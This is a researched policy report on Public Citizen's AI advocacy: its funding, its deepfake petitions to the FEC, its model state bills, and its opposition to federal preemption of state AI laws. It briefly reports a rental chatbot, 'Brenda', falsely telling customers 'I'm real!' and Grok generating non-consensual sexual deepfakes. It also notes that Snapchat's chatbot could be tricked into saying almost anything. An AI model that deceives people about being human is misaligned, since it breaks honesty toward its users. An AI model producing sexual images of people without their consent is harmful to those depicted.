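# Public Citizen's campaigns on AI: deepfakes, corporate power and preemption

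## What Public Citizen is and how it came to work on AI

Public Citizen is an American consumer-advocacy group based in Washington, D.C. Ralph Nader, a lawyer known for campaigning against unsafe cars, founded it in 1971 and sat on its board until 1980. For most of its history the group has worked on issues such as medicines, energy, trade and money in politics. It began working on AI in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then it has pressed for rules against deepfakes (realistic but false images, recordings or videos of real people, made or altered with AI) and opposed federal attempts to block state AI laws. In November 2026 it joined three other groups in suing five AI companies to halt the development of more capable models. ABC News covered the case in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

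### Legal form and money

Public Citizen consists of two corporations. According to the group's *About Us*, the Public Citizen Foundation handles research and public education, while Public Citizen Inc. handles lobbying and organising. The split follows US tax law, which lets donors deduct gifts to the Foundation, a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, but limits how much it may lobby. Public Citizen Inc., a 501(c)(4) organisation, can lobby freely, but its donors get no deduction. The group counts 1 million members and supporters across both and takes no money from governments or corporations.

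The Foundation is larger than the lobbying arm. It took in $26.7 million in the year to 30 September 2025, up from $19.9 million the year before, and spent $17.8 million, according to its *Financial Statements*. Contributions roughly doubled to $15.2 million, and grants brought in another $8.1 million. Its energy programme cost the most, at $4.1 million, and the Litigation Group, its in-house lawyers, cost $2.3 million. The lobbying arm had revenue of about $8.4 million in 2024, according to *Public Citizen Inc*, a profile on Impala, a site that compiles tax filings.

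The Foundation's accounts do not list AI separately, either among its programmes or among the funds that donors have restricted to a purpose. An outsider therefore cannot work out from them what the group spends on AI.

The Omidyar Network and Ford Foundation records cited here show no grant to Public Citizen earmarked for AI. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam, approved $205,800 for Public Citizen on 11 October 2023, but its public list states no purpose. The grant may have been for AI work, since the group had started that work in the spring and Omidyar was funding several AI and technology groups that autumn. A year later the Ford Foundation approved $300,000, which its *Core support to the Digital Trade Alliance* describes as support for consumer and human rights in international trade. That is technology policy, but hardly AI work.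 Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* does not list Public Citizen among the first recipients of Humanity AI, a pooled fund set up by Ford, Omidyar and eight other foundations.

In Pluribus News' *Omidyar Network funding pro-regulation groups to counter Big Tech lobbying*, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the tech industry coalition Chamber of Progress, accused Omidyar of funding many nonprofits that together form "kind of an echo chamber". The article names Public Citizen among the recipients and mentions its model bill on election deepfakes. The charge looks weak against Public Citizen in particular, because the 2023 grant equals about 1 percent of the Foundation's revenue in the financial year when Omidyar approved it. Omidyar and Ford also joined in buying nearly 50,000 shares in the AI company Anthropic, Pluribus News reported, and Anthropic is one of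 the five companies that Public Citizen sued in 2026.

### Who does the work

Robert Weissman and Lisa Gilbert lead the group as co-presidents, according to Public Citizen's *Experts*. Weissman is a lawyer who edited the *Multinational Monitor*, a magazine about multinational corporations, for twenty years, according to Tech Policy Press' *Robert Weissman*. Gilbert rose through Congress Watch, the division that deals with federal lawmakers, and was executive vice president before becoming co-president.

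Below them, staff from several departments work on AI. Craig Holman, a lobbyist on campaign finance and government ethics, provides the election-law expertise. Ilana Beller handles the state bills and is the contact for legislators who want to use them. Public Citizen has listed her as organising manager of its Democracy Campaign. Rick Claypool does research in the president's office, where he was a research director in 2023.

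Cheyenne Hunt held Public Citizen's federal technology portfolio in 2023 as Big Tech accountability advocate in Congress Watch and has since left. J.B. Branch took over the same title, which appears in Lawfare's *J.B. Branch*. Federation of American Scientists' *J.B. Branch* lists him as AI Governance and Technology Policy Counsel, and the Berkman Klein Center, a Harvard institute that studies the internet and society, lists him as Director of Federal AI Governance and Technology Policy. AI policy, which in 2023 was one part of a job about large technology companies, now has a director.

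### "Sorry in Advance!"

The group's first major statement on AI was *Sorry in Advance!* (Claypool and Hunt, 2023), published on 18 April 2023. The title comes from Snapchat, which had invited users to try its new chatbot while warning that it could be tricked into saying almost anything and apologising "in advance" for its deficiencies.

Claypool and Hunt sorted the harms of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound on request) into five areas:

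- **Democracy:** cheap political falsehoods, imitated voices of politicians, and fake "constituents" who flood lawmakers with messages.
- **Consumers:** scams, the harvesting of personal data, and chatbots that pass for people. One example was "Brenda", a property-rental chatbot that insisted "I'm real!" when customers asked.
- **Inequality:** biased outputs, job losses whose gains go to a few firms, and new means of abuse, such as pornographic images with a real person's face.
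- **Workers:** the use of artists' and writers' work without consent, and the low pay of the people who filter training data. Workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI reportedly took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour.
- **Environment:** the energy that training and running the models consumes.

Most of the evidence came from press reports and other people's studies, and the list included both harms that had happened and harms that were expected. It is therefore good evidence that these harms could occur but poor evidence of how often they did. For instance, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested Google's Bard chatbot and got false and potentially harmful narratives in 78 of 100 cases. The test measured what the chatbot would write for someone trying to extract falsehoods, not whether voters were deceived.

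The argument about self-regulation mattered more to the group's later work. Claypool and Hunt granted that OpenAI and others seemed to be making good-faith efforts to find and limit some harms, but they objected that such efforts do not last under competition. In 2019 OpenAI had held back an early language model, GPT-2, because of worries about misinformation and bias. By 2023 it was releasing far stronger models, and Microsoft and Google were racing to do the same. Claypool and Hunt also traced many of the risks to the business rather than the technology. A chatbot can work without its maker stockpiling personal data for marketing, but the maker profits from doing so. Companies can reverse voluntary concessions, too. OpenAI stopped training on some users' queries by default after criticism, but Claypool and Hunt pointed out that nothing obliged it to keep that policy. The federal guidance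 of the day, a White House "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" and a framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, did not bind companies either.

One of their own cases shows that a regulator can change what a company does, and that the change can distress users. Italian authorities moved against Replika, which sold AI "companions", over its use of personal data, and the company then switched off the chatbots' intimate features. Many users grieved, and a user forum posted links to suicide hotlines.

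Claypool and Hunt concluded that enforceable rules should come before wide release, and wrote, "Until then, we need a pause." A better-known open letter that spring called for a six-month halt to training systems beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, and more than 26,000 people had signed it by then, according to Common Dreams' *Experts Demand 'Pause' on Spread of Artificial Intelligence Until Regulations Imposed*. Claypool and Hunt wanted to pause the spread of products to the public instead, and to end the pause when the government acted rather than on a set date. They listed measures regulators could require, including testing before release and liability for damage, but did not say which would be enough to end the pause. The federal government imposed no pause, and the companies kept releasing new models.

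"Sorry in Advance!" deliberately set aside the possibility that advanced AI might escape human control. Weissman (2023) took the same position that autumn in *The Risks of AI and What We Can Do*, arguing that the frightening scenarios could not be dismissed but that other threats were more immediate and more certain. The 2026 lawsuit, by contrast, puts catastrophic risk at the centre. Public Citizen's demand for binding rules has changed much less. Branch's written testimony to a House committee in December 2025 still called for innovation "tethered to enforceable safeguards", and cited "Sorry in Advance!" in its first footnote (Public Citizen, 2025).

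### The tools and their limits

In the United States, the power to make the binding rules Public Citizen wants is divided between the states and Congress. States can legislate on most matters, including consumer protection, health and the conduct of elections, while Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it, such as regulating commerce between states. Where valid federal and state laws conflict, federal law wins, and Congress can also displace state law on a whole subject. Lawyers call this preemption, and Public Citizen has spent much of its effort since 2025 on the fight over whether Congress or the president should use it against state AI laws.

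A petition for rulemaking is a formal request that a federal agency issue, change or repeal a rule. Anyone may file one. It requires no new law from Congress, but the agency can act only within existing law and may refuse. In July 2023, Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign-finance law, to apply an old ban on fraud to deceptive AI in campaigns.

Public Citizen writes model bills for state legislatures, which offer a way around a slow Congress. Lawmakers can adapt these ready-made texts and introduce them as their own, which helps in the many states where legislators have few staff. The group's *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers* also offers experts to tailor the text and support sponsors while a bill is pending. The group also keeps trackers, which are state-by-state records of legislation on a subject. Lawmakers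 can use them to see what neighbouring states have done, and campaigners can use them to see where to push next. Trackers are a poor measure of the group's own influence, however, because they cover all legislation on the subject, whoever wrote it.

Joint letters have no legal force, but they are politically useful. A wavering member of Congress who receives one from unions, parents' groups and civil-rights organisations learns who would be angry about a vote. Groups can also produce them quickly, which matters when a clause appears in a large bill days before the vote.

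The group can sue to get an order that a company or an agency must obey, but it needs an existing law to rely on and a court that accepts its right to sue, and a case can take years. Public Citizen's website makes the fairly modest claim that litigation can "meaningfully slow abuses of power". In the 2026 case the group relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Public Citizen, Inc., the lobbying arm, as the plaintiff.

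### Seven model bills

By September 2026 the group offered model bills on seven subjects. One is intimate deepfakes, which show a person nude or in a sexual act without consent, and another is election deepfakes, which show a candidate saying or doing something that never happened. The other five involve chatbots, health insurance and wearable devices. Several of the bills address harms described in the 2023 report, but none corresponds to its chapters on workers and the environment.

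**Chatbot disclosure.** Companies would have to tell consumers when they are dealing with a chatbot. The worry is that someone will believe a doctor, therapist or financial adviser is answering, which is a more dangerous version of the "Brenda" problem. Maine passed a law in 2025 that requires disclosure when a chatbot in a commercial transaction could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Disclosure is a light remedy, and in 2023 Claypool and Hunt themselves doubted that Snapchat's warning would do much to stop people confiding in its chatbot.

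Insurers increasingly use AI to decide whether to pay for care, and patients often can't tell whether a person reviewed their case. Public Citizen wants medical professionals to review these decisions. It says AI has increased denials, often wrongly, but its summary of the bill doesn't give a figure for the increase. A 2024 California law, Senate Bill 1120, requires that a physician or other qualified professional, rather than an algorithm, decide whether a health plan can deny care on grounds of medical necessity.

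**Children's chatbots.** This bill addresses chatbots that foster an emotional relationship with a child. The group cites concern at the American Psychological Association, conversations that turn sexual whatever the user's age, and pending lawsuits that accuse chatbots of encouraging children to harm themselves or others. In 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 243, which sets safety requirements for companion chatbots, but vetoed another chatbot bill sponsored by the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, as Pluribus News reported.

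The Maine and California laws address the same subjects as the model bills, but they are not necessarily the result of Public Citizen's work. Other groups were also lobbying on these subjects, as the Common Sense Media bill shows.

Companies have begun to put chatbots into stuffed animals and other toys for very young children. An earlier version of Public Citizen's page listed five subjects, and chatbot toys are one of the two it has since added. The group says that the same language models that drift into sexual conversation with adults are unfit for toddlers, and that lawmakers still have time to act before such toys become normal.

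The other addition concerns wearable surveillance by smart glasses and similar devices that record the wearer's surroundings. If makers add biometric identification, which recognises people by their faces or other bodily features, a wearer could learn the name of any stranger in view, and the manufacturer could learn where that stranger had been. The group expects this to end anonymity in public and make harassment easier, particularly of women. It is asking states to legislate against a use that developers are still working towards, so its case for the bill rests more on a forecast than on recorded injuries.

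## Deepfakes: the federal petition and the model state bills

Public Citizen began its campaign against election deepfakes at the federal level. On 16 May 2023, four weeks after "Sorry in Advance!" came out, the group petitioned the FEC to act on fake campaign ads, according to Public Citizen's *FEC to Consider Rulemaking on Political Deepfakes*. The FEC has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Most decisions need four votes, so a request that only one party supports fails.

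### The petition to the FEC

The petition relied on an existing law, 52 U.S.C. §30124. Under this law, a federal candidate, or a candidate's employee or agent, may not "fraudulently misrepresent himself" as speaking or acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. The law also bars anyone from posing as a candidate's representative to raise money.

Weissman and Holman argued in Public Citizen's *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against 'Fraudulent Misrepresentation' Applies* that a deepfake of an opponent violates the first part. On this view, a candidate who publishes a fake video of a rival taking a bribe is speaking in the rival's name. They distinguished such a video from satire or caricature because its maker wants viewers to believe the event took place. They asked the commission to confirm this reading "in regulation or guidance".

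In June 2023 the FEC split 3-3 and therefore did not invite comments on the petition. The three Republicans cited a technical omission in it, and one of them, Allen Dickerson, also said the FEC lacked the power to regulate deepfake political ads, according to Roll Call's *Effort to regulate 'deepfake' political ads moves forward*. Public Citizen filed a second petition on 13 July that addressed the stated objections, and fifty members of Congress wrote in support. In August the commission voted 6-0 to take comments. Dickerson voted yes because the new petition met the formal requirements, but he still doubted that the FEC had the authority to regulate the ads.

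More than 2,000 comments arrived, and much of the argument was about what it means to misrepresent *oneself*. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign had shared AI-generated images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious-disease institute. Public Citizen cited the images as proof that candidates were already using deepfakes. The Republican National Committee replied that the statute forbids impersonation, not deception in general, and that the DeSantis campaign had never claimed to be Trump or to act for him. The Regulatory Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Campaigns* describes both positions.

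The Republican committee's reading fits the word "himself" better. But Dickerson, a critic of the petition, had already said that doctoring a document or airbrushing a photograph, "if intended to deceive, would already violate our statute". A campaign that airbrushes a photograph does not claim to be its opponent either, so the committee's reading would exclude one of Dickerson's own examples.

The Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group, objected that the FEC would need more context than a court would accept to decide whether a picture of a hug is intentionally damaging, and that the difficulty of telling misrepresentation from parody could discourage lawful speech. Even supporters of a rule conceded that the ban on damaging misrepresentation covers only candidates and their agents. Outside political committees could make the same video without violating the ban.

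On 19 September 2024 the FEC refused to start a rulemaking, by 3 votes to 1 with two abstentions. It then voted 5-1 for an interpretive rule, which explains how it reads existing law and creates no new binding obligation. Torchinsky and Roberts (2024) report both votes in *FEC Issues No New Rulemaking in the use of AI*. The FEC's chair, Sean Cooksey, preferred to decide case by case because the issue was new and the agency had little experience with it.

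Under the interpretive rule, the fraud ban is "technology neutral", so a campaign cannot escape it by using AI. The FEC's *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024) lists AI-assisted media beside forged signatures and altered documents as possible means of fraud. The commission did not answer Public Citizen's question of whether a video showing an opponent saying something they never said is fraudulent misrepresentation. Ellen Weintraub, the Democratic vice chair, said the commission could also have explained what effect a disclaimer has and whether a deepfake must be "deliberately deceptive" to break the law.

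Two other commissioners, Lindenbaum and Broussard (2024), wrote in *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule* that the interpretive rule "provides the sought-after clarity". In Public Citizen's *FEC Inaction Betrays its Mission, Leaves Elections Vulnerable*, Weissman called it "a compromised position". Weissman's description was more accurate, because the group had said it would accept guidance, but the guidance it got addressed a question that hardly anyone disputed.

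The FEC then lost the ability to go further when departures left it with three members at the end of April 2025, one short of the quorum it needs to make rules. Federal regulators were still "paralyzed" in March 2026, according to Intelligibberish's *Deepfakes Flood the 2026 Midterms as Federal Regulators Sit Paralyzed* (2026).

### The model election bill

State laws could avoid both the deadlock and the limits of the narrow statute. Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* begins by defining synthetic media as an image, audio recording or video of a person that someone has created or intentionally manipulated with digital technology so that it is realistic but false. This definition covers media made with conventional editing software as well as generative AI.

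Synthetic media counts as "a deceptive and fraudulent deepfake" if it depicts a candidate or party and meets two tests. The first is an intent to damage that candidate's or party's reputation, or to mislead voters in some other way. This test is easy to meet, since every attack ad aims to injure a reputation. The second test, which narrows the bill more, is that a reasonable person would either believe the item shows a real individual saying or doing something that never happened, or get a fundamentally different impression than the unaltered original would have given.

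The ban applies for 90 days before an election. It covers any person or organisation that distributes a deepfake, which closes the main gap in the federal statute. It applies only if the distributor knew, or should have known, that the item was a deepfake. Beller's slides in Alaska State Legislature's *A.I. Deepfakes And Chatbots* describe such laws as covering only people who "knowingly circulate" a deepfake, but the "should have known" standard also covers people who were careless.

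The ban does not apply to a deepfake with a label stating that the image, video or audio "has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". On video, the label must stay on screen throughout and be large enough for the average viewer to read easily. In audio, a speaker must read it at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes in longer recordings.

Satire and parody are exempt, even without a label. Broadcasters may show a deepfake in news coverage if they make clear that its authenticity is in doubt, and news publications may carry one if they state that it is inaccurate. A broadcaster that sells airtime for a deepfake is also exempt if it made a good-faith effort to check, or if federal law requires it to run the candidate's ad.

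The depicted candidate can ask a court to stop publication. Election authorities can also impose fines of up to $1,000, or up to $5,000 if the distributor intended to cause violence and $10,000 for a repeat violation within five years. The bill doesn't provide for prison terms or damages. A $1,000 fine is small for a well-funded campaign, so the court order matters most, and a candidate has to get one before voting ends.

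A case from the 2026 midterms shows how the clauses would work. In November 2025, the campaign of Representative Mike Collins of Georgia released a video in which his opponent, Senator Jon Ossoff, appears to mock farmers and defend a government shutdown. Intelligibberish reported that the audio was entirely fabricated and that a small on-screen label disclosed the use of AI. The video would probably meet the definition, since it shows a real candidate saying things he never said, to damage him. But the campaign released it about a year before the general election, far outside the 90 days. Had it run in October 2026, the dispute would have been about the label's wording, how long it stayed up, and whether an average viewer could easily read it. The bill also refers to candidates "on the state or local ballot", so it may not cover a US Senate race.

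Georgia had no such law anyway. A deepfake bill passed both chambers in March 2025 but failed the following January, according to Public Citizen's *Tracker* of election-deepfake legislation. A candidate had faked an opponent's words to damage him, as Public Citizen had foreseen in its petition, but it was still unclear under the federal interpretive rule whether a complaint by Ossoff would succeed.

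### How far the laws spread, and whose text they use

Five states had election-deepfake laws before 2024: California, Texas, Minnesota, Washington and Michigan. According to Public Citizen, Alabama became the 15th in May 2024 (*15 states enact laws to regulate AI deepfakes in elections*, a release reprinted by RNA News, 2024), Montana the 25th in May 2025 (*25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*), and Maryland the 30th in May 2026 (*30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*). Louisiana followed in June 2026.

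*Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (Axios, August 2026) cited a count by the National Conference of State Legislatures that found election deepfake laws in effect in 29 states. According to the count, courts had permanently blocked the laws in California and Hawaii. Most of the 29 states require disclosure. Minnesota and Texas prohibit election deepfakes for a set period before a vote, and Maryland prohibits them all year.

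The bills have had support from both parties wherever they passed. But Louisiana's governor vetoed two in 2024, Virginia's governor vetoed two in 2025, and legislators in Alaska and Massachusetts cut the deepfake provisions from larger bills in 2026.

Public Citizen (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that its model legislation had "assisted several state legislatures", without naming them. Delaware is very likely one. Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 15 of the Delaware Code*, approved in October 2024, follows the model almost word for word in its definitions, its label rules and much of its list of exemptions. The drafters shortened the defined term to "deep fake", but the exemptions still use the model's phrase, "a deceptive and fraudulent deepfake prohibited by this section". New Hampshire General Court's *Synthetic Media and Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes*, from the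 same year, has similar leftovers, including a definition of "synthetic media", a term that does not appear in the ban itself.

Shared wording can mislead, though, because Public Citizen may itself have borrowed the definition of synthetic media, which was already in a 2023 Washington law, Washington State Legislature's *RCW 29B.35.010*. Legislators also changed the provisions they adopted. Delaware made violations a crime and let candidates sue for damages. New Hampshire also added damages and extended protection to election officials.

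Elsewhere, committee records show that the group testified for bills that became law in Oregon, Maine and Maryland, and that Beller was a witness on Vermont's bill. This testimony does not establish that the group changed any votes. The Maryland General Assembly's *Committee Testimony and Witness Signup* (2026) lists Branch among several supporters of the state's bill, while the tech trade group TechNet and the local broadcasters' association asked for amendments.

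### The free-speech objection

The California case, *Kohls v. Bonta*, began after Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, published a parody campaign ad in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice ridicules her. Federal judge John Mendez blocked most of California's 2024 law, AB 2839, in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. The law allowed parody only with a label in type at least as large as any other text on screen, and Mendez found that the label would have filled the screen on Kohls's video. More broadly, he objected that the state was punishing political speech for its content when it had less restrictive remedies, such as answering a fake with the truth.

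The model bill avoids part of this because it places no requirements on satire. An earlier version of Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* had the same largest-font rule as California's law, but the current text requires only that the label be easy for viewers to read. Delaware and New Hampshire still have the stricter rule.

Minnesota's law is harsher but has survived so far. Distributing an election deepfake there within 90 days of a vote can bring up to 90 days in jail, according to the Wyoming Legislative Service Office's *Survey of Deepfake and Synthetic Media Legislation* (2024). Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged the law. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it, finding that it did not cover Kohls's labelled parodies and that Franson had waited too long to sue. Neither finding settles whether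 the law is constitutional. X Corp., the owner of the social network X, also challenged the law that April.

Public Citizen replies that a deepfake is a false report of an event, not an opinion about a candidate, and that its bill would require a label rather than ban the deepfake. Two other advocacy groups, Campaign Legal Center and Protect Democracy, told the FEC that a rule against electoral fraud would serve First Amendment values. Public Citizen's reply is a stronger defense of the label than of the court order. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that a false statement does not lose constitutional protection merely because it is false, so a state must also show a serious harm and a narrow remedy.

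The group has weakened its case by supporting bills much tougher than its model. As introduced, the Maryland bill carried up to five years in prison, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). Reason Foundation's *Maryland's proposed deepfake criminalization threatens the First Amendment* (2026) objected to attaching such a penalty to "subjectively defined terms". California and Hawaii have since turned to laws that are not specific to elections. California now requires disclosure of AI-generated images, and Hawaii prohibits using deepfakes of people in ads without their consent.

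### How much election deepfakes and labels matter

Before 2024, Public Citizen predicted a large number of deepfakes, and when it filed the second petition, Weissman warned that one "could swing the election results in 2024". That did not visibly happen, and R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) found "little evidence" that AI had affected the campaign on the scale people had feared. R Street, a free-market think tank, is sceptical of laws regulating election deepfakes, but Public Citizen's press releases on the campaign report no measured effect on votes that would contradict its finding.

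By August 2026 Axios was calling AI-generated attack ads and campaign content "rampant" in the midterms. That is evidence that such content is being used, but little evidence of whether it persuades voters. Beller tells legislators, "You only need one bad elections deepfake", which is closer to an argument for insuring against a disaster. One election without a damaging deepfake does not refute this argument, but the argument cannot establish how likely the disaster is or how much restriction of speech it would justify.

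The case for labels is also thin. Beller's Alaska slides recommend clear and prominent disclosure but cite no test of whether voters notice a label or discount what they have seen. The model's wording may also be too weak, because a viewer who reads that AI "manipulated or generated" a video could think it only improved the lighting. New Hampshire's label is clearer because it adds that the item "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur". Label rules also mainly affect people who obey the law. Lindenbaum and Broussard doubted that a "rogue actor" trying to influence an election would follow a disclaimer rule as a candidate's campaign would.

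### Intimate deepfakes

Intimate deepfakes directly harm the person they depict, so the case for regulating them does not depend on predicting what voters will do. Public Citizen offers states a model bill on intimate deepfakes. In Texas, it supported civil and criminal liability for people who make them as well as those who share them. One of the Texas bills it backed, SB 441, became law.

States passed laws on intimate deepfakes faster than on election deepfakes. Twenty-three states had laws on intimate deepfakes when Public Citizen launched its *Tracker* of this legislation. By October 2025, the tracker listed laws in 46 states, all but two of which protected adults as well as minors. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) independently counted 45 states in July 2025, up from 32 in January.

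Congress also passed the Take It Down Act, by 409-2 in the House, and President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025. The law makes it a crime to publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid notice, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that duty, according to Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*. Gilbert had endorsed the bill in June 2024, and Public Citizen signed Americans for Responsible Innovation's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Coalition Letter* (2025) urging the House to pass it.

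Some groups that often side with Public Citizen on technology disagreed. EFF, the digital-rights group, says the removal system threatens free expression, privacy and due process. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* quotes a letter in which several civil-liberties groups object that the removal system lacks the criminal provisions' exceptions for consensual pornography and matters of public concern. A platform with 48 hours to decide has good reason to delete lawful material. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which represents victims of this abuse, declined to support the bill.

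Public Citizen's own criticism was that the Act did too little for victims. As the group told the Senate subcommittee in 2025, the Act gives them no right to sue, so victims whom platforms fail must rely on state law. The Senate has since passed the DEFIANCE Act (*S. 1837*), which would create one. The removal duty took effect in May 2026, and by August advocates were complaining to Axios that removals were inconsistent.

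In the same 2025 statement, the group warned that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was turning ordinary photographs of women into sexualised images. The problem grew much worse that December. On 28 December, Grok reportedly produced about one non-consensual sexual deepfake a minute, according to Public Citizen's *Third Letter Sent to OMB Urging the Suspension and Removal of Grok*, and some of that month's images involved apparent minors.

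Public Citizen and 29 other organisations addressed this letter to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for federal agencies' use of AI. Their argument concerned federal procurement of Grok, which the government was offering to all its agencies under a single contract. OMB's own guidance tells agencies to stop using an AI system when they cannot adequately reduce a foreseeable risk of severe harm. The groups asked OMB to suspend agencies' use of Grok, investigate how it had won approval, and require disclosure of its safety tests. They had already sent letters about Grok's accuracy and bias in August and October 2025, and agencies could still use it when they wrote this third letter.

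## Federal attempts to block state AI laws

Public Citizen's work in the states depends on states being free to regulate AI. Between May 2025 and June 2026, members of Congress proposed three times to take away much of that freedom, and President Trump tried to restrict it by executive order. Public Citizen opposed all four attempts.

### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to their budget bill. They used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to develop or use.

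Branch set out Public Citizen's case on 21 May in *Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Is Dangerous and Reckless*, a statement to a House subcommittee. Branch argued that states had acted where Congress had not. Half of them had laws against election deepfakes, Utah regulated mental-health chatbots, and North Dakota required doctors rather than automated tools to make health-care decisions. Supporters of the moratorium said Congress would write a federal law later. Branch answered, "There is no bill. There is no timeline. There is no plan." Preemption would therefore create a vacuum rather than a national standard, Branch argued, and Congress would repeat its mistake of leaving social media alone for years.

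That was a fair description of the moratorium. Even Bullock (2026), whose legal commentary *Congress Should Do Something* favours federal AI legislation, described it as replacing state laws with "essentially nothing".

Other parts of Branch's case were weaker. The statement listed harms Americans would face under preemption, including wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors and a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian. But those harms happened while states were free to legislate, so they are better evidence that rules are needed than that state laws prevent harm. One example, an algorithm that underestimated the danger from violent partners, came from Spain, according to the footnotes in Public Citizen (2025). Branch also wrote that Congress had failed to enact "even the most basic protections", two days after Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which Public Citizen had supported.

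Branch also argued that state rules could not be stifling innovation when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Those valuations are poor evidence of how state rules affect small firms, and Colorado's AI Act, one of the state laws Branch praised, had not yet taken effect.

After the House passed the bill, 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states (130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent) asked Congress to drop the moratorium. Beller backed them in Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption*, calling the provision a "thinly veiled gift to Big Tech". Senators considered a five-year compromise, then voted 99-1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium.

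### The defence bill and the executive order

Efforts to preempt state AI laws continued after the 99-1 vote, which did not mean that all 99 senators had rejected the idea for good. In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", as WLF (2026), a pro-business legal foundation, recounts. Republicans in Congress then tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act. Because Congress passes this defence bill every year, it is an attractive place for provisions that might fail on their own.

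Public Citizen announced its opposition to preemption in a memo on public opinion. Thirty-six state attorneys general separately urged Congress to reject it. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in", according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. The defense bill text that Congress released on 7 December left preemption out.

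Three days later Branch testified before a House committee. Public Citizen objected there to preemption and to related proposals to weaken regulatory agencies and give AI developers broad legal immunity. Trump signed Executive Order 14365 the next day.

A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order puts pressure on states. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the order's two main tools. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for federal broadband programme money not needed for building networks.

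In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. By late November the FTC's statement was still a proposal.

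Colorado replaced its AI Act after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. It relies mainly on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they were hardly its only cause, since the original law was controversial and the legislature had already amended it once.

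### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act to gather comments before introducing a bill. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan had favoured more oversight of AI, and wrote that she backed the draft because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April.

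Unlike the moratorium, the draft contained federal rules. The largest developers would have to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, report safety incidents and hire federally licensed auditors. According to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, these rules would turn the leading state safety laws (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315) into national standards. State attorneys general could help enforce them.

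In return, for three years states could not make or enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant a developer's work on a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it was safe enough to release. States could still regulate how companies deployed, offered and used AI. They would also keep product-liability claims and general laws on subjects such as civil rights, employment, privacy and child sexual abuse material.

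Public Citizen opposed the draft by signing a letter to congressional leaders on 18 June, published as Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The signatories called the draft "a federal ban on state regulation of AI" and denied that it was any narrower than earlier attempts. But it was narrower than the moratorium, which covered laws on all kinds of AI systems for ten years, whereas the draft covered laws on model development for three.

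### The case for one national rulebook

Supporters of preemption usually argue that companies cannot follow fifty sets of rules. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Even laws with the same purpose can differ. California gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

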